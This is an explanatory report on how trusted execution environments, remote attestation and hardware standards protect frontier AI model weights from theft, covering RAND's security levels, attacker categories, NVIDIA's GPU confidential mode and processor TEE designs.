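# Attestation and Trusted Hardware Standards for Protecting Frontier AI Model Weights

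## What trusted execution and attestation do for model weights

Trusted execution and attestation are linked techniques for running software on a computer without having to trust its operators. In trusted execution, the processor isolates one program's memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the administrators. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement of what it is and what it is running, so that a remote party can check the statement before sending anything secret. A company might use both to process payroll or health records on rented servers. Developers of frontier AI models, meaning models at or beyond the most advanced of their time, also need to keep the models themselves secret.

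### What a copy of the weights gives away

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, defines them as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One trillion parameters take up about 1 terabyte at one byte each, or 2 terabytes at two bytes each. A single consumer drive can hold that much, and a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can carry 1 terabyte in under 15 minutes.

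Whoever has that file and knows the model's architecture (the order and layout of its calculations) can run the model on any suitable hardware. A competitor can reuse the stolen weights, train them further or sell access to them at negligible marginal cost, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory. Further training can also remove a model's refusals. A developer can close the account of a customer caught misusing a model over the internet, but can't recall a stolen file. RAND therefore considers an attacker who steals the weights to have a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them. The weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic advances behind them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

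Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that weights are easier to defend than most trade secrets because they are a discrete digital object that a developer can keep in a few places. Research insights, by contrast, spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. If the only readable copies of the weights exist inside hardware that blocks their export, most routes to theft close. Experts seem to find this approach, which the industry calls confidential computing, attractive. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 people from industry, government and research, who ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities. The ranking reflects their opinions and does not measure how well the hardware works.

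### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Security engineers usually describe data as at rest when it is in storage, in transit when it is crossing a network, and in use when it is being processed. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives these definitions. It was published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers. Weights pass through all three states whenever a server starts to serve a model. The file moves from a disk or cloud storage across the data-centre network to the server, then loads into the memory of the GPUs or similar accelerators that do most of the arithmetic.

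Encryption protects model weights well in storage and transport, because nobody needs to read them there. A thief who copies the disk or taps the network gets ciphertext, which is useless without the key. But to run the model, each layer of the neural network must multiply its inputs by weights and add the products. Standard ciphers don't preserve the arithmetic relationships between numbers, so doing this with encrypted weights would produce noise. The machine therefore has to hold the decrypted weights while it runs the model.

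Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, would avoid this in principle. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet mature enough to serve AI models at the scale and speed required. The Confidential Computing Consortium rates it low on both speed and data size, and notes that it cannot by itself show that the machine did the right calculation.

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the machine can read the decrypted weights. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, states in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction. Encrypting the disk does not help, because the key sits in the same memory as the data. The weights are also exposed for a long time. *CloakLM* notes that companies serve models from rented accelerators and shared data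 centres, where a finished set of weights stays unchanged across millions of requests.

### The protected environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor or accelerator that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Under the Consortium's definition, it gives some level of assurance that outsiders cannot read the data inside it or alter its data or code. Outsiders include other programs, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the administrators and the owner of the hardware. For weights, code integrity matters as much as data secrecy, because the program inside the TEE handles the decrypted weights and a tampered program could write them outside the TEE.

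The Consortium defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use through computation in a hardware-based, attested TEE. The attestation requirement rules out some TEEs, such as Arm's TrustZone, which ANSSI leaves out of its analysis because TrustZone cannot prove to a remote party what code it is running. The TEE must be based in hardware because whoever controls a lower layer of a computer can undo protections in a higher one. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, one operating-system module isolates a program, but another module could switch that isolation off.

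A server processor isolates a workload by encrypting its memory. It decrypts data from main memory with a key specific to that workload, works on it inside the TEE, and encrypts it again before writing it back. The key stays in the hardware, where no software on the machine can access it. An accelerator with its own TEE receives encrypted weights, decrypts them, and keeps the unencrypted copy in its private memory. It also turns off debugging and performance-measuring features, which could leak what it is computing.

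Intel's SGX, an older design, protects one part of a program, so developers had to split their software in two. Newer designs, such as AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA, run a whole virtual machine as a TEE, called a confidential VM. Existing software runs in a confidential VM without source code changes, which suits the large software stack behind an AI service, but this puts much more code inside the protected boundary.

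That code counts because it belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, the TCB includes everything from the chip through the host's operating system and hypervisor to the application. A confidential VM removes the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor from the TCB, but the processor, its firmware and everything inside the VM remain, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. According to ANSSI, cloud providers also often insert their own start-up firmware into the customer's VM, so the real TCB may be larger than the customer supposes.

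Experts disagree about how much protection trusted execution and attestation provide. The Consortium's stated aim is only to make reading a TEE's contents no longer "economically or logically viable" for the machine's operator, and it concedes that nation states may weigh the cost differently. ANSSI considers the technology too weak to stop a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and notes that researchers have regularly bypassed it for a decade. It still recommends confidential computing as an added layer, preferably on dedicated hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends the technology, where available, for the top two of its five security levels, which grade protection by the strength of the attacker.

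Much of the disagreement depends on where the machine is located. A developer that adds TEEs inside its own guarded data centre gets the extra layer of protection that ANSSI endorses. It can also use them to protect the weights from its own insiders, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the owner's staff should have no direct access to the weights of the most dangerous models. If a developer instead rents machines from a provider it distrusts, it relies on the hardware more than ANSSI thinks wise.

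### Measurements and the root of trust

Isolation protects the weights only if someone can verify that it is on, because a dishonest host could start the same program in an ordinary virtual machine and read the weights as they loaded. The hardware therefore has to report what it started, which it does with measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of firmware, code or configuration, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The hash alone does not show whether the code is safe, so someone has to know the correct value in advance, which is called the reference value.

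The vocabulary of attestation comes mostly from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical specifications. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, January 2023) describes a device with start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating-system kernel. The read-only code measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader measures the kernel before starting that. Each stage records its measurement where the next stage cannot alter it, so a corrupted bootloader cannot erase the evidence that it was corrupted.

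Nothing measures the read-only code itself. It belongs to the root of trust, which holds the chip's identity keys and is the starting point for the other checks. Outsiders have to rely on the chip maker's assurances about this code, so choosing a chip maker means trusting it.

### One remote attestation, role by role

RFC 9334 divides attestation among several roles. Suppose a developer keeps the key to its encrypted weights in a key service, and a server requests the key.

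- The **attester** is the server. It produces evidence, a set of signed claims about itself.
- The **endorser** is usually the chip's maker. It vouches for the hardware, typically with a certificate for a signing key that exists only inside that chip.
- The **reference value provider** supplies the known-good measurements. The chip maker does this for firmware, and the developer can do it for its own inference software.
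- The **verifier** checks the evidence and issues a signed conclusion, the attestation result.
- The **relying party** is the key service, which acts on that result.

In the Confidential Computing Consortium's version of the attestation exchange, the verifier opens a secure connection to the server and sends it a nonce, a fresh random value. The server passes the nonce to its trusted hardware, which gathers the measurements, signs them together with the nonce, and returns the signed evidence through the server. The verifier then checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values. The nonce prevents an attacker from recording honest evidence and presenting it again later from a compromised machine. The verifier also needs the endorsement, because the signature alone proves only that someone had a key.

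Birkholz and colleagues separate the verifier's appraisal from the relying party's decision, and each follows its own policy. A verifier might report that a server is genuine but runs firmware two versions old. The relying party, such as a key service, could accept that for a small test model but refuse it for frontier weights.

They also describe two routes for the messages. In the "passport" model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result and shows it to relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. A server can reuse a stored passport, so a key service that accepts one must limit its age.

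### From start-up to key release

One use case in RFC 9334 is protecting a machine-learning model. A device proves its state, and a service then releases the model or the key that decrypts it. The example below details this process for one server with one accelerator. Its release procedure follows the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the ciphertext in ordinary storage. The decryption key stays in the key service.
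2. The server starts. Its processor's root of trust begins the chain of measurements, and the processor hashes the contents of the confidential VM as the VM launches.
3. The accelerator starts from a root of trust of its own, measures its firmware and enters its protected mode. The confidential VM asks it for signed evidence and sets up an encrypted channel to it.
4. The VM generates a temporary key pair. It then requests evidence from the processor that contains its measurements, the nonce and the public half of the pair. It sends this off along with the accelerator's evidence, which makes it what Birkholz and colleagues call the lead attester of a composite device.
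5. The verifier checks both sets of evidence and reports to the key service.
6. If the result satisfies its policy, the key service encrypts the weights' key to the temporary public key and sends it back. The host relays the message but cannot open it, because the private half never leaves the VM.
7. The VM decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator and passes them across. The accelerator decrypts them and begins to serve the model.

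Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another arrangement in which only the accelerator can use the key and the server's processor just passes ciphertext along, so fewer components handle unencrypted weights.

Neither a person nor the host's software handles a readable copy of the weights during the seven steps. But a check at start-up covers the machine only as it was at that moment. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a public review draft led by the US non-profit MITRE, that a workload can pass at boot and later load unauthorised code or begin to leak data, by which time it already has the key.

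### Who writes the standards

No single organisation covers the whole chain. Six bodies write most of the documents on which it depends.

| Body | What it covers |
|---|---|
| IETF | The roles and messages of attestation, and formats for evidence and reference values |
| DMTF, an industry association for managing computer systems | SPDM, a protocol with which a host authenticates a device, such as an accelerator, and collects its signed measurements |
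| PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCI Express | The link between processor and accelerator, including its encryption and the rules for attaching a device to a confidential VM |
| Trusted Computing Group | The Trusted Platform Module, a security component that stores and signs measurements, and DICE, a method of deriving a device's identity from its hardware and firmware |
| Open Compute Project | Shared designs for data-centre hardware, including a root of trust that chip makers can build into their products |
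| NIST, the US standards institute | Catalogues of security controls, tests for cryptographic modules, and guidance on securing AI systems |

In the example, standards from the Trusted Computing Group and the Open Compute Project mainly cover how each chip starts and identifies itself. DMTF and PCI-SIG standards cover communication between the VM and the accelerator, and IETF standards define the message formats used with the verifier. NIST's catalogues help an organisation decide which controls the whole system should meet.

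RFC 9334 is informational and is not on the IETF's standards track. It defines roles and leaves data formats to other specifications. One of these, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, is a format for endorsements and reference values. It was still at draft 10 in early 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. A separate body, GlobalPlatform, writes TEE specifications and the profiles that laboratories use to evaluate products under the international Common Criteria scheme. In October 2025, ANSSI found that no such profile yet covered the remote, attested execution that protecting weights depends on.

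## Deciding which attackers the hardware must stop

Before buying hardware, a developer has to decide which attackers it wants to stop, because a trusted execution environment works against a cloud administrator who tries to read a server's memory but not against a customer who trains a rival model on the service's answers. Much of the later work on weight security sorts attackers with a scale from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

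### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five categories called operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, defined by the people, time, money and head start behind a single operation. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the matching category. For each level, RAND also lists a benchmark, the minimum set of measures it thinks the level requires.

| Category and level | Effort comparable to | Typical attackers | Confidential computing in the benchmark |
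|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | No |
| OC2, SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | No |
| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | No |
| OC4, SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Yes, when available |
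| OC5, SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most | Yes, in purpose-built devices |

The budgets understate what states can do because they leave out the tools a state already has. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. It is also less confident about SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers, whereas systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" theirs.

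OC3 combines criminal groups, which have money and tools but no access, with insiders such as a disgruntled researcher, who has few resources but may already have permission to use the weights. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The difference matters when choosing hardware, because a TEE can stop an insider who runs the servers but does much less against one who approves the code that runs inside it.

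RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates the chance that a single operation using each one would succeed against an ordinary technology company. For bribery, the estimate is up to 20 percent for OC1 and OC2, 60 to 80 percent for OC3 and OC4, and more than 80 percent for OC5. Planting a spy as a job candidate has little chance of working for attackers below OC4, but a 40 to 60 percent chance for OC4. These figures are rounded expert opinions. The experts agreed less about the two strongest categories of attacker, and they differed widely on side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signals such as timing or radio emissions.

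### What RAND asks of confidential computing

Up to SL3, RAND relies on conventional controls. SL2 calls for 256-bit encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a key management system. SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, limits staff to software interfaces that make copying difficult and requires several people to authorise sensitive actions. But those interfaces depend on the operating system underneath, and so on whoever administers the machine. At SL4, RAND stops trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware at critical points, and it adds confidential computing on these conditions:

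- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks. RAND noted that confidential computing on GPUs did not have this in 2024.
- A key generated inside the TEE must encrypt the weights, and the TEE must be the only place that stores it.
- The TEE must run only audited, signed code that the developer has specified in advance. That code may output the model's response, but never the weights or their key.

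RAND added "when available" because the technology was not ready for production on GPUs in mid-2024. It kept the measure in the benchmark because its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.

RAND's rule about keys, read literally, excludes the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, because that design's key service holds the weights' key outside the TEE. A developer that writes "SL4" into a requirement should therefore specify whether a key service may hold the key outside the TEE.

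For SL5, RAND recommends a new kind of device modelled on the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that uses cryptographic keys without revealing them. The device would hold the weights themselves and allow only inference and restricted fine-tuning. The hardware would enforce those limits, so an attacker could not remove them by getting malicious code signed. RAND knew of no existing implementation. It also asks for an enclosure at "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. That standard has only four levels, so a buyer can't copy the requirement as written.

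Even at these levels, confidential computing is one defence among several. RAND recommends four independent security layers at SL4 and eight at SL5, each able to protect the weights if all the others fail. A hardware cap on outgoing data could be one of these layers. At RAND's example figure of 5 percent of the weights' size per year, a thief who had defeated the TEE would need 20 years to send out a full copy. Some of the experts thought such caps extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

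### What has changed since 2024

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker categories but renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5. They also added ISL1 to ISL5 for algorithmic insights, the research know-how behind a model. They suggest that an organisation might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights than its algorithmic insights. "SL4" in an older document about weights means WSL4.

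SL5 remains out of reach for ordinary commercial use. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 report, argues that the United States would be years away from protecting AI systems against hostile states even if its security came to depend on doing so tomorrow. He says no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He wants public funding for confidential computing and attestation suited to AI workloads, and for hardware that withstands physical and side-channel attacks.

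RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about a narrower goal. It proposes data centres that only run models, with strictly separated systems and one-way network links, and concludes that developers could build them now from proven technology. Because these data centres would have fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also sets out requirements for the top security level.

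The attacker categories may become outdated sooner than the security levels. Their budgets are based on human labour, and Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. A group with an OC2 budget might then be able to carry out attacks that used to require an OC3 team. Developers already seem to be reacting to this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, describes offensive cyber capability as the biggest driver of change in Anthropic's latest risk assessment, including its appendix on weight security.

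### Three places to run a model

The location of a server determines who can touch it, and so which attackers start with an advantage.

In its own data centre, a developer controls who enters, and the people with privileged access are its system administrators, its technicians and anyone who has stolen their credentials. With a TEE in place, a thief who bribes or impersonates an administrator still has to defeat the hardware, so the most dangerous insiders are the people who sign inference code or run the key service. The developer can also impose RAND's physical rules, such as the SL4 requirement that no person or pair of people can reach the machines without further approval. These protections remain if the TEE fails.

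Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) describes three parties in a rented cloud: the model's owner, the user whose data goes into the model, and the provider that hosts both. The provider's administrators control the host, and its technicians can open the server. An attested TEE blocks the administrators' usual ways of reading memory, but the technicians still have physical access. RAND accepts standard cloud data centres at SL1 and SL2. For SL4, it suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide enough isolation, and it wants the developer's hardware to have at least a separate room.

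The hardest case is a model that a customer runs on its own premises. The customer owns the building, employs the administrators and can spend as long as it likes with the machine. The TEE is almost the only technical barrier between the customer and the weights. The developer can use attestation to check which chip and code are running, but not who is near the server. A contract can forbid the customer from opening the server, but the developer may never learn of a breach.

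Location also affects exposure to governments. RAND's estimates mostly assume a foreign state working in secret, and RAND warns that weights will be much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. This applies whether the site belongs to a cloud provider or a customer. For a model that needs SL4, a customer's premises look like a poor choice until accelerators can withstand physical attacks.

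### NVIDIA's threat model as a worked example

NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for running a proprietary model on machines that the model's owner does not control. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company divides responsibility among seven parties. The ones that matter most for the weights are these:

- The **model provider** supplies the encrypted weights and the contents of the confidential VM, and sets the conditions for releasing the key.
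- The **platform operator** runs the host, storage and network. NVIDIA trusts it to keep the service available, but not with keys, unencrypted weights or decrypted memory.
- The **key-release authority** checks the attestation evidence and releases the key. By default it has no administrative control over the host or the VM.
- The **confidential-computing software provider** supplies the attestation and measurement tools. It gets no production keys unless it also operates the key-release service.

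These parties agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network paths, logging rules and the key-release policy. They don't have to show each other all their source code.

According to NVIDIA, the design protects against a host administrator reading the VM's memory, an attacker copying unencrypted weights from disk, theft of keys from a VM's usual secret stores, and the use of standard debugging tools on the workload. Staff with privileged access to the infrastructure should not be able to see weights or keys "through normal platform control". This wording limits the protection to the tools an operator has at work and leaves out attacks with laboratory equipment.

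NVIDIA excludes the following attacks:

- **A malicious guest image from the model provider.** This mainly threatens the customer, whose data the image could leak. The weights face a similar risk if an attacker corrupts the developer's build process and gets a bad image approved.
- **Vulnerable inference code.** An attacker who exploits a bug in this code is already inside the protected environment, where the weights are readable. Attestation would still succeed, because the flawed code matches its approved measurement.
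- **A compromised attestation or key-release administrator.** Such a person could approve the wrong measurements or send the key to the wrong machine.
- **Side channels and physical attack.** Both target the hardware on which the other protections rest.

NVIDIA also excludes applications that log users' data and operators who shut the service down. Neither gives anyone the weights.

This architecture alone would not meet RAND's SL4 conditions. RAND requires a TEE that resists physical attack, which NVIDIA's design does not cover. RAND also requires audited code, while NVIDIA suggests source review, outside audits or reproducible builds (which let others confirm that a program matches its source) only as options for high-assurance deployments. The design is strongest against people who have administrator rights but cannot physically attack the chip, so it is useful in a developer's own data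 centre or a well-run cloud. On a customer's premises, the customer may be the physical attacker that NVIDIA excludes.

### Thefts that bypass the TEE

Some attackers don't need to read protected memory. In model distillation, they train a second model to imitate the first one's answers. In model extraction, they send carefully chosen queries to work out some of the weights or build a close copy. On extraction, RAND cites *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. Both methods use the query access that a service must give its customers, so memory encryption and attestation don't stop them. RAND's countermeasures include limits on the number of queries per account at SL3, and output filters and small random changes to outputs at SL4. RAND considers these less reliable than most of its other measures.

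Other attackers look for a copy that the TEE does not cover. Weights are stored on training clusters and research systems before a service loads them, and a developer may have many saved versions. RAND warns that a single less secure copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence. Its SL2 benchmark therefore requires the developer to prevent stray copies or search for them regularly.

Backups make this harder. A separate RAND table of security controls for model weights recommends regular backups in secure locations, along with encryption in storage and in transit. It has no control for weights in use, so a developer could follow the whole table without using a TEE. But running every production server in a TEE would not protect weights in an unencrypted backup. SL5 is the strictest on this point and forbids any alternative way to recover a lost key, even if the data is lost for good.

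### What developers claimed in 2026

Developers' documents do not always use RAND's scale. Anthropic, for example, grades its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL). Its February 2026 Risk Report covers ASL-2 and ASL-3 protections in one appendix and the security of model weights in another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from the rest of the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

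Anthropic's recommendations for the industry include RAND's SL4, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on an earlier release of version 3. He reports that Anthropic still applies ASL-3 measures across its models and now requires protection against insiders. He also reports that it recommends the industry extend this protection to everyone up to and including the chief executive. Recommending SL4 for the industry does not mean that Anthropic claims to have reached it.

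Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned in 2025 to raise security only to SL2 for models that substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover criminal syndicates or insiders. He read OpenAI's 2025 plans as committing to no concrete security measures, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their plans since, and plans for future models are weak evidence of how well a company protects its current ones.

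Outside checks have been narrow. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined one part of Anthropic's February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, with access to some unpublished material. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The review did not assess weight security.

Auditors also have no agreed test for confirming a RAND level, because RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In a later study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, RAND identified capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement as the four elements that a working compliance regime needs. Until such a regime exists, anyone who hears that a developer is "at SL3" should ask which copies of the weights the claim covers and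 who tested it.

### Matching attackers to protections

The table assumes that the TEE works as its maker intends and that the key service releases keys only after successful attestation.

| Attacker | What the TEE and attestation do | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen disk or backup | Keep the key away from unapproved machines | Encryption of every copy |
| Host administrator, or a hacker with the same rights | Block the normal ways of reading weights from memory | Prompt fixes for TEE flaws, limits on physical access |
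| Hacker who exploits the inference code | Little, because the code runs inside the TEE | Small, audited code and limits on outgoing data |
| Insider who signs code or runs the key service | Little, if that person can act alone | Approval by several people, logs that nobody can edit |
| User who copies the model through its answers | Nothing | Query limits, monitoring, small changes to outputs |
| Person with physical access and laboratory equipment | Depends on the chip; NVIDIA excludes this attacker | Guards, tamper-resistant enclosures, a site the developer controls |
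| Top-priority state operation (OC5) | Add one obstacle | SL5 isolation and devices that RAND says still need development |

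## Choosing processors and accelerators that can isolate weights

On a server that runs a large model, software could read the weights on the main processor (CPU), which loads them, or on the accelerators. A TEE on one does not protect the other. For each chip, a developer needs to know how it keeps the machine's operator out and whether it can do so without help from the other chip.

### How a processor keeps the hypervisor out

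A hypervisor normally has full control over the memory of its virtual machines (VMs). It divides memory into blocks called pages, usually 4 kilobytes each, and keeps tables that record which page each VM uses for what. To isolate a confidential VM, the processor has to take away some of that control but still let the hypervisor start, pause and stop the VM. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA all do this with encrypted memory, checks on page ownership, and a signed measurement of what the VM contained at launch.

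*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that in TDX and AMD's SEV family, an engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts each confidential VM's private memory with a separate temporary key. CCA also encrypts the memory of its confidential VMs, which Arm calls realms. A hypervisor that copies private memory therefore gets ciphertext at best.

A hypervisor can misuse pages that it can't read. Suppose a VM is about to send a page of harmless log text over the network. If the hypervisor changes its tables so that the same address points to a page of weights, the processor decrypts that page with the VM's key as usual, and the VM sends out the weights. A hypervisor could also replace a page with an older copy. Page ownership checks are meant to stop both attacks. AMD's original SEV encrypts memory without these checks, which is why *NVIDIA Secure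 AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP to customers who use AMD processors.

| Design | What checks page ownership | What measures the VM and signs the report |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | The processor, using a table that records each page's owner and the address where the owner expects it | A separate security processor on the chip, with a key unique to that chip |
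| Intel TDX | The TDX module, Intel-signed software that controls the VM's private page tables and runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor | The TDX module takes the measurement, and an SGX enclave from Intel signs the report |
| Arm CCA | The processor, using a table that separates realm pages from the host's; firmware called the Realm Management Monitor keeps realms apart | The Monitor measures the realm and signs for it; the chip's root of trust signs for the platform |

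The hypervisor still loads the VM's first software. As the hypervisor hands over each memory page, the trusted component adds the page's contents and position to a running hash. The signed report includes the final hash.

The launch hash covers only what the hypervisor loaded at launch, which is often just start-up firmware. Later measurements must cover the operating system and the inference program. A developer that checks only the launch hash may confirm that the firmware is correct without knowing which program will handle the weights.

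All of these designs have flaws. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of security flaws in SEV-SNP and four of flaws in TDX. One of the SEV-SNP studies, *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025), describes an attack on AMD's page ownership table. Operators can fix many such flaws with firmware and microcode updates, so a buyer should also ask how quickly the vendor and the cloud provider deliver these updates.

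The choice of accelerator narrows the choice of processor. For confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. Its 2025 white paper does not list Arm processors as an option.

### What NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks

Without confidential mode, a host administrator can read and change a GPU's control registers and memory over PCI Express, the link between processor and accelerator. This access goes through address windows called BARs. In confidential mode, a firewall inside the GPU closes most of these windows.

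Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University measured how confidential mode limits a host's access to registers on an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. Their program acted as a hostile host and read every position in the GPU's 16-megabyte register window. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 0.02 percent did, which left 1,042 readable positions. NVIDIA keeps some registers open so that operators can manage the card, but it does not publish what each one does, so the researchers could not say whether the open registers are dangerous. They asked NVIDIA to explain them.

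Nertney and Mandakolathur list other routes that confidential mode closes:

- **The management controller.** Servers have a small second computer that lets technicians update and repair them remotely. It can still see the card's general health, but it can't reach a customer's data.
- **JTAG.** Engineers use this hardware debugging port to inspect chips.
- **Performance counters.** These measure how a program uses the GPU.

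Programmers need performance counters to tune their software, so NVIDIA also offers a developer mode that encrypts data as usual but leaves the counters on. Developer mode protects weights less than full confidential mode does, so a key service should not release a production key to a GPU running in it.

### Which firmware enforces it

Three small processors inside the GPU handle most of its security functions. NVIDIA has published little about them, so Gu and colleagues inferred their roles from driver code, intercepted messages and NVIDIA's patents.

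1. The **Foundation Security Processor** (FSP) starts first. It checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the next processor. On some boards, a separate chip also checks the FSP's own firmware.
2. The **GPU System Processor** (GSP) manages the GPU. It also agrees on a shared secret with the NVIDIA driver inside the confidential VM, from which both sides derive the keys that protect their traffic.
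3. The **Secure Processor** (SEC2) appears to set up the protected part of the GPU's memory, switch the GPU into confidential mode and produce the attestation report. It also decrypts some of the data that arrives from the VM.

Even this outline is uncertain. Speakers at NVIDIA's 2023 GTC conference said the FSP sets up confidential mode and performs attestation, while the company's patents describe SEC2 doing both. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because a developer has to trust both processors anyway. They also found signs in the driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, so findings about Hopper's boot sequence may not apply exactly to Blackwell.

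The GPU accepts only code signed by NVIDIA, which keeps a hostile host from loading its own firmware but also prevents a customer from replacing this firmware with a version it has audited. NVIDIA has authenticated GPU firmware since the Volta V100, and later added encrypted firmware and the ability to revoke old versions. Hopper added an on-chip root of trust and measured boot, so a developer can require a particular firmware version.

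### Where the weights are readable

In NVIDIA's usual arrangement, the confidential VM decrypts the weights and then re-encrypts them for the GPU, so any software in the VM with access to the right memory can read them. The ciphertext reaches the GPU through a shared buffer, and the GPU stores the decrypted weights in an area NVIDIA calls the compute protected region.

Gu and colleagues state that code and data must end up in plaintext in the GPU's memory, where access rules protect them. Host software can't read the protected region, and once a program on the GPU has used the region, the hardware stops that program from accessing memory outside the region. The GPU's copy engines encrypt any data they move from the protected region to unprotected memory. A reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory's contents before the host can see the memory again.

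NVIDIA's wording could lead a buyer to expect the GPU to encrypt its own memory. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on Hopper and Blackwell, and Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". But *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a 2026 explainer by elsiejang1, says that access control protects the H100's memory and that the GPU does not encrypt it at runtime, which agrees with the account by Gu and colleagues. NVIDIA's phrases may refer to the processor's memory and to data being transferred. Unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise in writing, a developer should assume that the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory chips.

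Those chips share a package with the GPU. An attacker would have to open the package to probe them, and Gu and colleagues think this would probably destroy the GPU. NVIDIA does cover simpler physical attacks, such as a device that records traffic on the PCI Express link or the processor's memory bus.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so it matters how many GPUs the protected area can include. Hopper's first confidential mode gave one GPU to one VM. A later mode, Protected PCIe, gives a VM all eight GPUs in a server but doesn't encrypt the traffic between them over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs.

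A white paper may describe a feature before the software supports it. Nertney and Mandakolathur described Blackwell's eight-GPU mode in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month listed only single-GPU support for the B200, a Blackwell GPU for data centres (NVIDIA, 2025). A later NVIDIA post, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, lists eight-GPU support on servers with B200 and B300 chips. Developers should therefore check the release notes for the exact GPU, driver and firmware they plan to use.

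In 2026, NVIDIA presented the Vera Rubin NVL72 at CES, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera processors. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the whole rack forms one security domain, which protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states". According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every bus and is the first to offer confidential computing across processors, GPUs and NVLink at that scale.

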